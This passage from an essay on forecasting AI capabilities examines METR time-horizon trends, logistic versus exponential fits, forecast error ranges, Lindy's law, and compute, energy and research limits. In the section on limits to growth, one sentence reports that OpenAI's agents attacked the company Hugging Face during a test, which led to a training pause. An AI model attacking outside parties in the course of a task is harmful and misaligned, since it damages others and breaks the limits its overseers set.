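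The slope also depends on the test tasks. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days. Starting from the same 320 minutes, that rate would give 54 hours after a year instead of 93.

METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent readings by up to 20%, matters less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program had penalised steep curves of success against task length, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. If Opus 4.5's reading fell by the full 20%, the three forecasts would drop to 15, 30 and 74 hours, or slightly lower because past growth would also have been slower. But a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, so models would reach a given horizon about one month later on the fastest trend and two months later on the slowest.

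### The models

O'Neill and colleagues extend METR's trend in 80% time horizons to 2030, when they expect AI to be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. They fitted their line to only 10 of the 32 models in METR's data, the ones with "gpt" in their names. That leaves out every Claude and Grok model, as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Five of the ten are versions of GPT-4.

A forecast about AI in general shouldn't depend on product names, but the selection seems to have made little difference here. The doubling time is about seven months for the ten models and 6.8 months for all 32.

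O'Neill and colleagues' chart of growth rates across AI has a more serious selection problem. They started with 298 measures, including investment, patents and model size, and fitted an exponential curve to each. They kept the 158 for which the curve fitted reasonably well and the doubling time was positive and fairly precise, then chose 12 to illustrate the exponential growth of AI. A measure that had stalled or fallen could not have passed this filter. The chart can therefore show how fast the growing measures grew, but it is not evidence that measures of AI usually grow exponentially.

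Forecasters also have to decide what to do with models that set no record, and with months in which companies release many models at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways. One version kept only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases from three large companies. The other two used the best score available on each day, with or without smoothing the jumps between records, so that a busy release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four, which supports them better than a good fit to one version would.

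### Exponential or logistic

A straight line through logarithms assumes that the growth rate stays constant. On a logistic curve with ceiling L, the growth rate at value y is

k(1 − y/L),

where k is the rate at the very start. It falls as the curve rises:

| Share of the ceiling reached | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, as a share of k | 99% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 10% |

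When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 10%, which would lengthen a doubling time of 196 days to 218. That slowdown would be too small to detect in METR's data on the old tasks, where the interval for the doubling time since 2019 ran from 162 to 223 days. Yet the quantity could grow only tenfold more, and it would reach the inflection point in about 20 months, or roughly three of its original doubling times. A trend can therefore look exponential less than two years before it starts to flatten, and it would look much the same if the ceiling were a thousand times higher.

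*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, tests this on the individual task results. It fits four shapes to models' underlying ability: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), two curves that steepen, and one that levels off. All four predict task success about equally well, with an average squared error of 0.067 and nearly the same score for predicting results left out of the fit. But their forecasts differ widely. The first three all eventually reach tasks that take a person a month, while the levelling curve almost never does.

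Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who worked on the original paper, pointed out that the reanalysis had left out the oldest models and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly steepening curve would fit the whole record well. The reanalysis's author then added the older models, which produced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well, but the four shapes still scored about the same. With these data, a forecaster's choice among them depends mostly on what they believed beforehand.

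### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made the best-known case for a logistic curve in February 2026. By their account, METR's original paper had tried one too and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues used METR's readings for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

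h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. If that was right, the horizon was already gaining fewer minutes each month when they published.

They also proposed a reason why growth might have looked exponential up to then. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on two technologies:

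h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" covers the size of the model, its data and most of its training. "Reasoning" covers training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The reasoning term is zero for models without this training. Base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, gains from reasoning kept total ability rising as growth in base ability slowed. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

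Ge and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about the product of several logistic curves that are equally steep and have evenly spaced inflection points. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. At first every curve contributes to the total growth rate. Each one stops contributing after it passes its inflection point, and the product levels off after the last inflection point. A series of S-curves can therefore look roughly exponential for a long time.

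The theorem explains how growth could continue through several plateaus, but it doesn't account for the recent shortening of METR's doubling times, because the total growth rate can only fall in the theorem's simplified setting. The fitted model can produce acceleration because its reasoning term starts at zero and adds to growth already under way. But the model provides no evidence against a third technology following. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they built in a plateau unless there is another breakthrough, and they leave others to judge whether one is likely.

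### What the errors show

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their mean squared error. Taking the square root gives the typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two technologies, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two technologies, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
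| Two technologies, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has by far the smallest error in the table, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues say themselves. They fitted that curve by minimising the same error the table reports. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-technology models to success rates on tasks. The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. That model becomes METR's exponential as γ₂ shrinks to zero, so it should be able to fit equally well, but its squared error is more than eight times as large. The table also scores every curve on the points used to fit it, which favours the single logistic because it has three adjustable numbers and METR's exponential has two.

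Fitting minutes instead of logarithms also changes how much each model affects the curve. Suppose a curve predicts twice GPT-4's measured 5.4 minutes and 10% more than GPT-5.1 Codex Max's measured 173. In minutes, the squared errors are 29 and 299, so the error on the newer model counts about ten times as much. In natural logarithms, they are 0.48 and 0.009, so the error on GPT-4 counts about fifty times as much.

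A fit that minimizes error in minutes almost ignores the years before mid-2024, because even the best models then had horizons of less than ten minutes. For example, a logistic curve that passes 100 minutes in June 2025 and reaches about 173 that November would put GPT-4's horizon at well under a minute. That is too low by a factor of more than five, but it adds little to the total error in minutes.

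Logarithms suit these data better, because the uncertainty in METR's readings is roughly proportional to their size. The interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes. Part of that uncertainty is common to all the models because they are tested on the same tasks. Even so, a curve that passes within five minutes of these readings isn't much more credible than one that passes within 18 minutes.

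### The models that came next

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted was therefore at about 100 minutes in June, its inflection point, and levels off at roughly 200.

The preprint is dated 9 February, but METR's January table already included a result of 289 minutes on those tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the preprint's data. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone could not rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes. But Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with 719 minutes.

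That reading comes from METR's newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 310 minutes, still less than half of Opus 4.6's reading. When METR leaves out the public tasks, the reading falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, and when it fits other reasonable curves, the reading falls by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated task lengths might account for another 30%, though METR can't exclude anything from zero to 60%. Of these reductions, only one close to 60% would bring the reading below 310 minutes by itself. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours.

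The fitted curve was therefore too low almost as soon as it appeared. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, lists the paper first among forecasts that put a trend's leveling off too early. The new readings don't fit the seven-month doubling time either. That trend, extended from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, gives about seven hours for February 2026, well short of Opus 4.6's twelve.

Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they were only trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. The failure of their curve doesn't refute this modest claim, because someone could fit a new logistic curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, and the data might not exclude that one either. But they also claimed that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. The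 version for the machine learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past. That claim requires their particular curve to be about right, not just some logistic curve to be possible, and their curve was wrong.

A fairer way to compare shapes is a hold-out test, which means fitting each curve to early data and comparing it with later data. Epoch AI did this with eight shapes on four measures of ability, repeatedly predicting the next six months and then adding one more reading to the fit. On three of the measures, including METR's horizon, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

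This supports Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning caused the recent acceleration. It doesn't show whether a plateau is near, because none of the eight curve shapes Epoch tried levels off. Several steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers during training. Forecasters should be careful about applying the faster rate to other kinds of work.

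### The error range

Even with the right curve, a forecast needs a range that widens further into the future. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how quickly the range should widen and tested their answer on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer.

They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, y, changes by a constant amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

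y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

In this model the shocks are permanent. If an unexpected invention halves the cost one year, later progress starts from the lower cost. An ordinary straight-line fit treats each departure from the line as temporary, so its errors don't accumulate and its distant forecasts look more certain than they are.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, multiply by τ and add the result to the latest value. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the forecast can go wrong in two ways:

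- **New shocks.** Each future year adds a shock with variance K², so τ years add τK².
- **A wrong drift.** An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake every year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ².

The total variance is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

With ten past changes, the typical forecast error is about 2.7 times the yearly noise (√7.5) at five years and 4.5 times (√20) at ten. New shocks cause most of the error until the forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, after which error in the estimated drift causes most of it.

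The natural logarithm of transistor cost, for example, fell by 0.50 a year, with noise of 0.24. With ten years of data, we would expect the cost to fall about 150-fold over the next ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.9 in either direction. This gives a wide range, from about 50-fold to 430-fold, but a typical error moves the date at which transistors reach a given cost by only about two years.

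The formula assumes that K is known, that one year's shock tells us nothing about the next, and that the drift and the noise stay the same. None of this is quite true in practice:

- If the forecaster estimates K from the same m changes, the expected squared error grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). With ten changes, the typical errors become 3.1 and 5.1 times the yearly noise.
- Good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of forecasts from past dates, using only six years of data for each, and the squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts. With the correlation between shocks that best matched those errors, the multiples for ten changes are 3.6 and 5.9 even if K is known.
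- The drift can change for good, as it does on a logistic curve. The test partly covers this, because some of the technologies did change course. But Farmer and Lafond had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for lack of clear improvement over the whole record, among them nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

Applying the formula to AI takes it beyond the range in which it was tested. Even on METR's slowest trend, the logarithm of the time horizon grows by 1.3 a year, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies. The formula was also tested on costs, and a time horizon is not a cost.

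As a rough guide, the years from 2019 to 2025 supply about six yearly changes, so the typical error one year ahead is 1.08 times the yearly noise. The forecast of 19 hours becomes a range of 15 to 25 hours if the horizon is as noisy as the cost of transistors, or 8 to 47 hours if it is as noisy as the cost of DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were usually noisier, which favours the wider range. However, METR's original readings lay close to a straight line, which favours the narrower one.

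The forecast of 93 hours is less well supported. It relies on about two years of data, and the correction for estimating the noise requires more than three yearly changes. Measuring models more often would improve the estimate of the noise but not of the drift, because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last readings. From GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320, for instance, the horizon doubled about every 150 days, regardless of the readings in between. METR's line through all the readings since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

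The formula also treats each measurement as exact. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Even with no shocks and a doubling time of exactly 196.5 days, that interval widens the 19-hour forecast to a range of 10 to 44 hours.

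## Judging how long a trend will last

Farmer and Lafond's formula shows how far a forecast may stray from the trend line, but it assumes that whatever produced the trend will keep producing it. Forecasters need a reason to believe that. Some rely only on how long the trend has lasted, without claiming to know its causes. Others work out what drives the trend and ask how long each driver can keep growing.

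### Arguing from age alone

Scott Alexander made the argument from age in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* in May 2026. He was answering people who expect AI progress to flatten soon because every exponential eventually does. Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process, as when epidemiologists know how fast a disease spreads and how many people it can infect. He argues that anyone without such a model of AI should fall back on Lindy's law, which holds that a process nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the law gives AI's rapid improvement seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

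The 22% rests on reasoning that the Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott first used on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969. Suppose a trend will last D years in all, and someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is T years old. The fraction T/D is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if D is less than T + t, which means that T/D is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

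t / (t + T).

For a trend seven years old, the chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) gives a rule for estimating how much longer something will last from its present age. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting between a third of its age and three times its age again, or from 2⅔ to 24 more years. It fell after 20. The rule's 95% range runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. Of the 44 Broadway plays running on the day the paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within that range. But the range is very wide. For a trend seven years old, it runs from about two more months to 273 more years.

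In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) reaches the same formula without assuming that we observe the trend at a random moment. Suppose the trend has the same risk k of ending every year, but k is unknown, and every value from zero to some maximum K is equally likely. For a given k, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−kt). Averaged over all possible values of k, the chance is about 1/(Kt) when t is large. A trend that has already survived T years therefore has a chance of about T/(T + t) of surviving t more, which is Gott's rule again. This chance rises with T because longer survival is evidence that k is low, although k itself doesn't change as the trend ages.

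Ord also shows that "as long again" has to refer to the median remaining life. Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but under the formula that gives 22%, the average remaining life is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. For the average to equal the trend's present age, the chance of surviving another t years must be the square of T/(T + t), which raises the chance of the trend ending within two years from 22% to 40%.

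### Choosing the starting date

The choice of starting date matters even more:

| Trend counted from | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition | 14 years | 12.5% | 2040 |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1.7 years | about 54% | early 2028 |

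Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting date. He applies the law to the time since the trend last changed shape, which suggests a later one. Ho and colleagues found such a change in April 2024, when the frontier began to improve almost twice as fast. Counting from then gives a 49% chance of another change within two years. That change could also be a further acceleration, so the chance of a plateau is lower than 49%.

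One can't say when the trend began without deciding what counts as the same process. Someone who thinks larger training runs have driven progress throughout will choose an early date, while someone who thinks reasoning models started something new will choose 2024. The percentage the formula gives therefore depends on a judgement about causes, even though the argument was supposed to need no knowledge of them.

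A trend's age is still a useful check on overconfidence. Judging from age alone, someone could be 90% sure that a trend will end within two years only if it began less than three months ago, and 90% sure that it will last five more years only if it is already 45 years old. No plausible starting date for modern AI supports either claim.

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks even this gives the rule too much credit. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008), he agrees that half the dogs in a random sample are in the first half of their lives, but denies that this tells us anything about a dog we know to be twelve years old. Once we know the age, the forecast depends on what we already believed about how long such things last. Gott's rule follows only if that belief treated every time scale alike, and Caves would use the rule only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale.

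In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department, six of them over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice its current age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott could expect to win $3,000 by his own rule, but he declined, saying the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs died before reaching twice their 1999 ages, so Caves would have won every bet.

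Ord accepts that the estimate can be very inaccurate for things like dogs and people, and recommends it as a starting point for someone who knows little besides a thing's age. AI forecasters know much more, including roughly what a training run costs, how fast chip makers are expanding and how much electricity a data centre uses. Each of these sets a time scale for how long the trend can last.

### What has been growing

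Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-3 took about 10²³ five years earlier, so the increase between the two fits that rate.

Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. At the rates Cotra and Alexander gave for falling prices, a dollar buys 1.2 to 1.3 times as much computation each year. The rest, about fourfold growth a year, has to come from larger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips.

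The supply of computing power is also growing more slowly than training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated in November 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power doubles every year. If that share started at 2%, it would reach 64% five years later. Training runs couldn't keep growing at that pace for long afterward unless chip production sped up, and developers also need chips to serve their customers.

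Counting operations understates what the chips can do for those customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in a year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This matters because developers now improve their models partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, and the estimates disagree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates: Epoch AI's finding that the necessary training computation halves every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about threefold a year from a study of prices by Gundlach and colleagues. Another post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the cost of matching an existing model might fall 60-fold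 a year. One person replied that 60-fold is too high but threefold is too low.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve are fragile, as Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year shows. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, they needed to know how much extra computation improves a model when nothing else changes. They took this from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes by one method. The first two families give estimates of about fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third gives twentyfold. The researchers trust the third family less but found no good reason to exclude it.

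Their figures also show what each driver contributes. On their ability scale, a fivefold increase in training computation adds about 0.27 units, and better algorithms add about 0.30 a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The total, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 a year they measured at the frontier. So if training runs stopped growing but algorithms kept improving as before, AI would still progress at about half its usual speed.

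### Limits on growth

If fourfold annual growth in training compute had to come entirely from larger budgets, a training run that cost $1 billion today would cost $256 billion in four years and more than $1 trillion in five. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than the year before. That is fast growth, but far below fourfold.

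This also weakens the argument from age. Ord found that Lindy's law can still hold if the risk of ending rises steadily over time, but fails if the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age. A trend that needs four times as much money each year may well be closer to the exponential case than to one with a constant risk.

**Electricity.** In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Suppose the computation chips do per unit of energy grows 1.4-fold a year. If the largest site's computing power grew fivefold a year, its demand would reach about 150 gigawatts after four years, or nearly a third of average electricity use in the United States. At 2.5-fold growth it would reach about 10 gigawatts, which would be difficult to build but is imaginable. Developers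 can split a training run between several sites, but it would still need the same total power.

AI processors need fast memory right beside them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes years to build. Supply can still jump when companies have planned for it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 processors. But one supplier's best quarter may only reflect a product launch, so it is weak evidence of the growth rate for a whole year.

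Training runs are growing much faster than the supply of text written by people. Alexander observes that researchers keep finding ways around the shortage, and that nobody knows how long they can continue. Go programs avoided it completely by learning from games against themselves, which worked because the winner can be determined from the rules. AI systems can do something similar in programming and mathematics when a computer can check the answer. This doesn't work for tasks that only people can judge, so a shortage of data could slow progress on those tasks while scores on programming tests keep rising.

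Laboratories can also decide to pause training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards.

A pause of a few weeks shifts the curve right by a few weeks without changing its slope, and it may not delay the frontier at all if a rival takes the lead. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would change the slope. Amodei called for coordination on the pace of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Forecasters can't predict from past growth whether such an agreement will happen, because there hasn't been one before.

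### If computing power grows more slowly

These limits make slower growth in computing power likely at some point. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A, and that efficiency improves according to

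dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ sets how much more experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Algorithmic progress then also depends on growth in computing power, so halving that growth eventually halves the growth of the time horizon.

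Whitfill and colleagues forecast computing power from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that the growth rate of 2029–2030 would continue afterwards. In this forecast, computing power grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models complete one-month tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

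A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen at the slower pace. Suppose the horizon starts at two hours and doubles every seven months for three years, then every fourteen months. When the pace changes, a month of work (167 hours) is about one doubling away, so models reach it about nine months late. A year of work (2,000 hours) is almost five doublings away, so they reach it nearly three years late.

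To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In both families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, and the slopes were similar. The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge, because they estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

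Recent history is a bigger problem for the model, which starts from the observation that time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. METR's time horizons and Ho and colleagues' measure of ability both began rising faster around 2024, but Epoch AI reports no similar jump in training computation. Unless spending on experiments accelerated instead, something other than computing power must have sped up progress, and the obvious candidate is training models to reason.

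The dates are also outdated. By early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours, and a month of work is only 3.4 doublings beyond that. Models would reach a month in mid-2027 at METR's rate since 2023, or around the beginning of 2028 at the slower rate since 2019. Both dates are at about the time the projected slowdown begins or earlier, so the slowdown would hardly delay this milestone. It could still delay models from handling tasks that take a person a year.

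Forecasters can't say how much a slowdown matters until they settle whether algorithms would keep improving without more computing power. Combining Ho and colleagues' figures with their formula for time horizons gives these doubling times:

| Yearly growth in training computation | Algorithms improve at the same rate regardless | Algorithms depend on computing power, as Whitfill and colleagues assume |
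|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5 months | 7 months |
| None | 7.6 months | Growth eventually stops |

If training computation grew only as fast as chip sales, the horizon would still grow about 5.3-fold a year on the first assumption and 3.3-fold on the second. So anyone who expects AI progress to stop soon because computing power can't keep growing fivefold a year also has to explain why algorithms would stop improving.

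### When one technology replaces another

A limit on one technology ends a trend only if no other technology replaces it. New kinds of engine kept the airspeed record rising for about seventy years, until an American SR-71 spy plane set the current record in 1976. Lindy's law would then have implied about a 3% chance of the trend ending within two years, but it had just ended. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15 rocket plane had flown twice as fast in 1967. According to Alexander, the trend ended because no country had enough reason to pay for the next generation of aircraft.

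Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, lasted as long as it did because companies kept putting vastly more labour and money into research. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a finding that this research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. A forecaster who saw only a graph of transistor counts would have missed how much harder the growth was becoming to sustain.

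The benefits of Moore's law also changed over time. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors made processors run faster. Then heat became a problem, and clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles a second. Manufacturers began putting several processor cores on each chip, and AI researchers moved to graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Someone forecasting AI progress from clock speeds would have wrongly predicted a plateau, though the speed of old single-core programs did level off.

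The shift to reasoning models looks like a similar change in the source of growth. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the existing trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. This shows that the field has replaced a source of growth once, while the old one was still working, but not that another replacement is ready.

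The airspeed case suggests checking whether a faster method already exists in some form and whether anyone has a reason to pay for it. Companies that plan to spend $725 billion in a year have a reason to look for one. AI differs from airspeed in this respect, but only as long as investors expect a return.

### When AI does the research

AI systems might find the next method themselves, which could speed up progress. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still set its priorities.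 Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

Thorstad doubts that such feedback can produce an intelligence explosion, mainly because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. An AI doing research would face the same difficulty, although Thorstad grants that machines are better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge.

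Suppose that E in the equation Whitfill and colleagues use stands for all research effort instead of computing power alone, and that AI does the research, so that effort grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger. Thorstad's argument shows that β is above zero, but β has to be above λ to rule out acceleration in this model.

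His example of Moore's law even supports the opposite conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times (a factor of eighteen), while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, so λ in the equation was about five times β. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. The ratio may be very different for AI algorithms, and no one has measured it well.

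Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. If Anthropic's 26% measured researchers' time, and Claude did that part instantly, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35. Experiments could be the part that doesn't speed up, because they need computing power, however brilliant the researchers are. Whitfill and colleagues assume this, and say their model stops applying if AI research labour can drive progress without more computing power.

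Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For the sake of argument, he grants that they may come close to human intelligence. He also concedes that declining productivity may not seriously hinder a smaller advance on current knowledge. His case is therefore much stronger against a runaway acceleration than against a few more years of growth at the present rate.

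So far, public measurements show little sign of acceleration from this source. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, according to its dashboard, updated in November 2026. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although the company's October figures showed that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March. The best evidence of acceleration is the speedup METR found in Anthropic's internal index, though that index covers tasks that are easy to check.

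Ho and colleagues tested how soon an index like Epoch AI's would reveal a change of pace. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where the rate had not changed. So forecasters would probably notice a large acceleration quickly, but they would need other evidence before believing it. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign, and suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider once AI systems do more than half of that research. Only AI companies can measure this share directly, and Sarma and colleagues expect competition to make them reluctant to publish it.

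## From rising scores to an intelligent machine

Even if the growth continues and AI systems reach the score or time horizon a forecaster has named, the argument still needs the link premise to connect that level with machine intelligence. Critics have objected since the 1960s that machines can keep improving at particular tasks without coming any closer to intelligence.

### The first-step fallacy

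In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and that they would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought such optimism rested on what he called the first-step fallacy, the mistake of taking an early success as a sign that the last step will succeed too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the point in his attacks on AI. His brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

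The monkey does get nearer to the moon, by less than a ten-millionth of the distance if the tree is 30 metres tall. But the tree ends, and nothing the monkey learns by climbing will take it beyond the top. The objection holds for AI only if intellectual work requires some ability that more of the same progress can't supply. Otherwise, it would apply equally to a hiker who has covered 100 kilometres of a 1,000-kilometre path, even though the hiker's progress is a good sign.

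Someone might learn such a fact from how a method works. The Go programs of the 1990s had no good way to judge a position, so looking two moves further ahead would not have made them masters. Someone might also learn it from the results, if one ability stayed at zero while developers multiplied their resources and every other ability improved. Both kinds of evidence concern one method, and researchers can change methods.

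In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no existing or imaginable program could work out that "pen" means a child's playpen in "The box was in the pen", because a reader has to know how big boxes and pens are. He was right about the programs of 1960, but today's language models, which learn from text instead of following hand-written rules, handle such sentences easily.

Dreyfus's record is similar. Armstrong and colleagues find him remarkably prescient for an outsider. In 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess programs were still a long way off. He also claimed, wrongly, that computers couldn't deal with the ambiguity of language. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of his argument that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm from Google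 DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against human players.

Armstrong and colleagues ask whether building an intelligent machine will take grind or insight. Grind means reaching a goal through enough work and resources, and people can often predict how long that takes. Insight means having an unexpected idea, such as one that proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and its timing is much harder to predict. A forecaster who extends a trend usually assumes that grind will be enough. The first-step fallacy is a good reason to ask for evidence for that assumption, but it isn't evidence against it.

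### How high the line has to go

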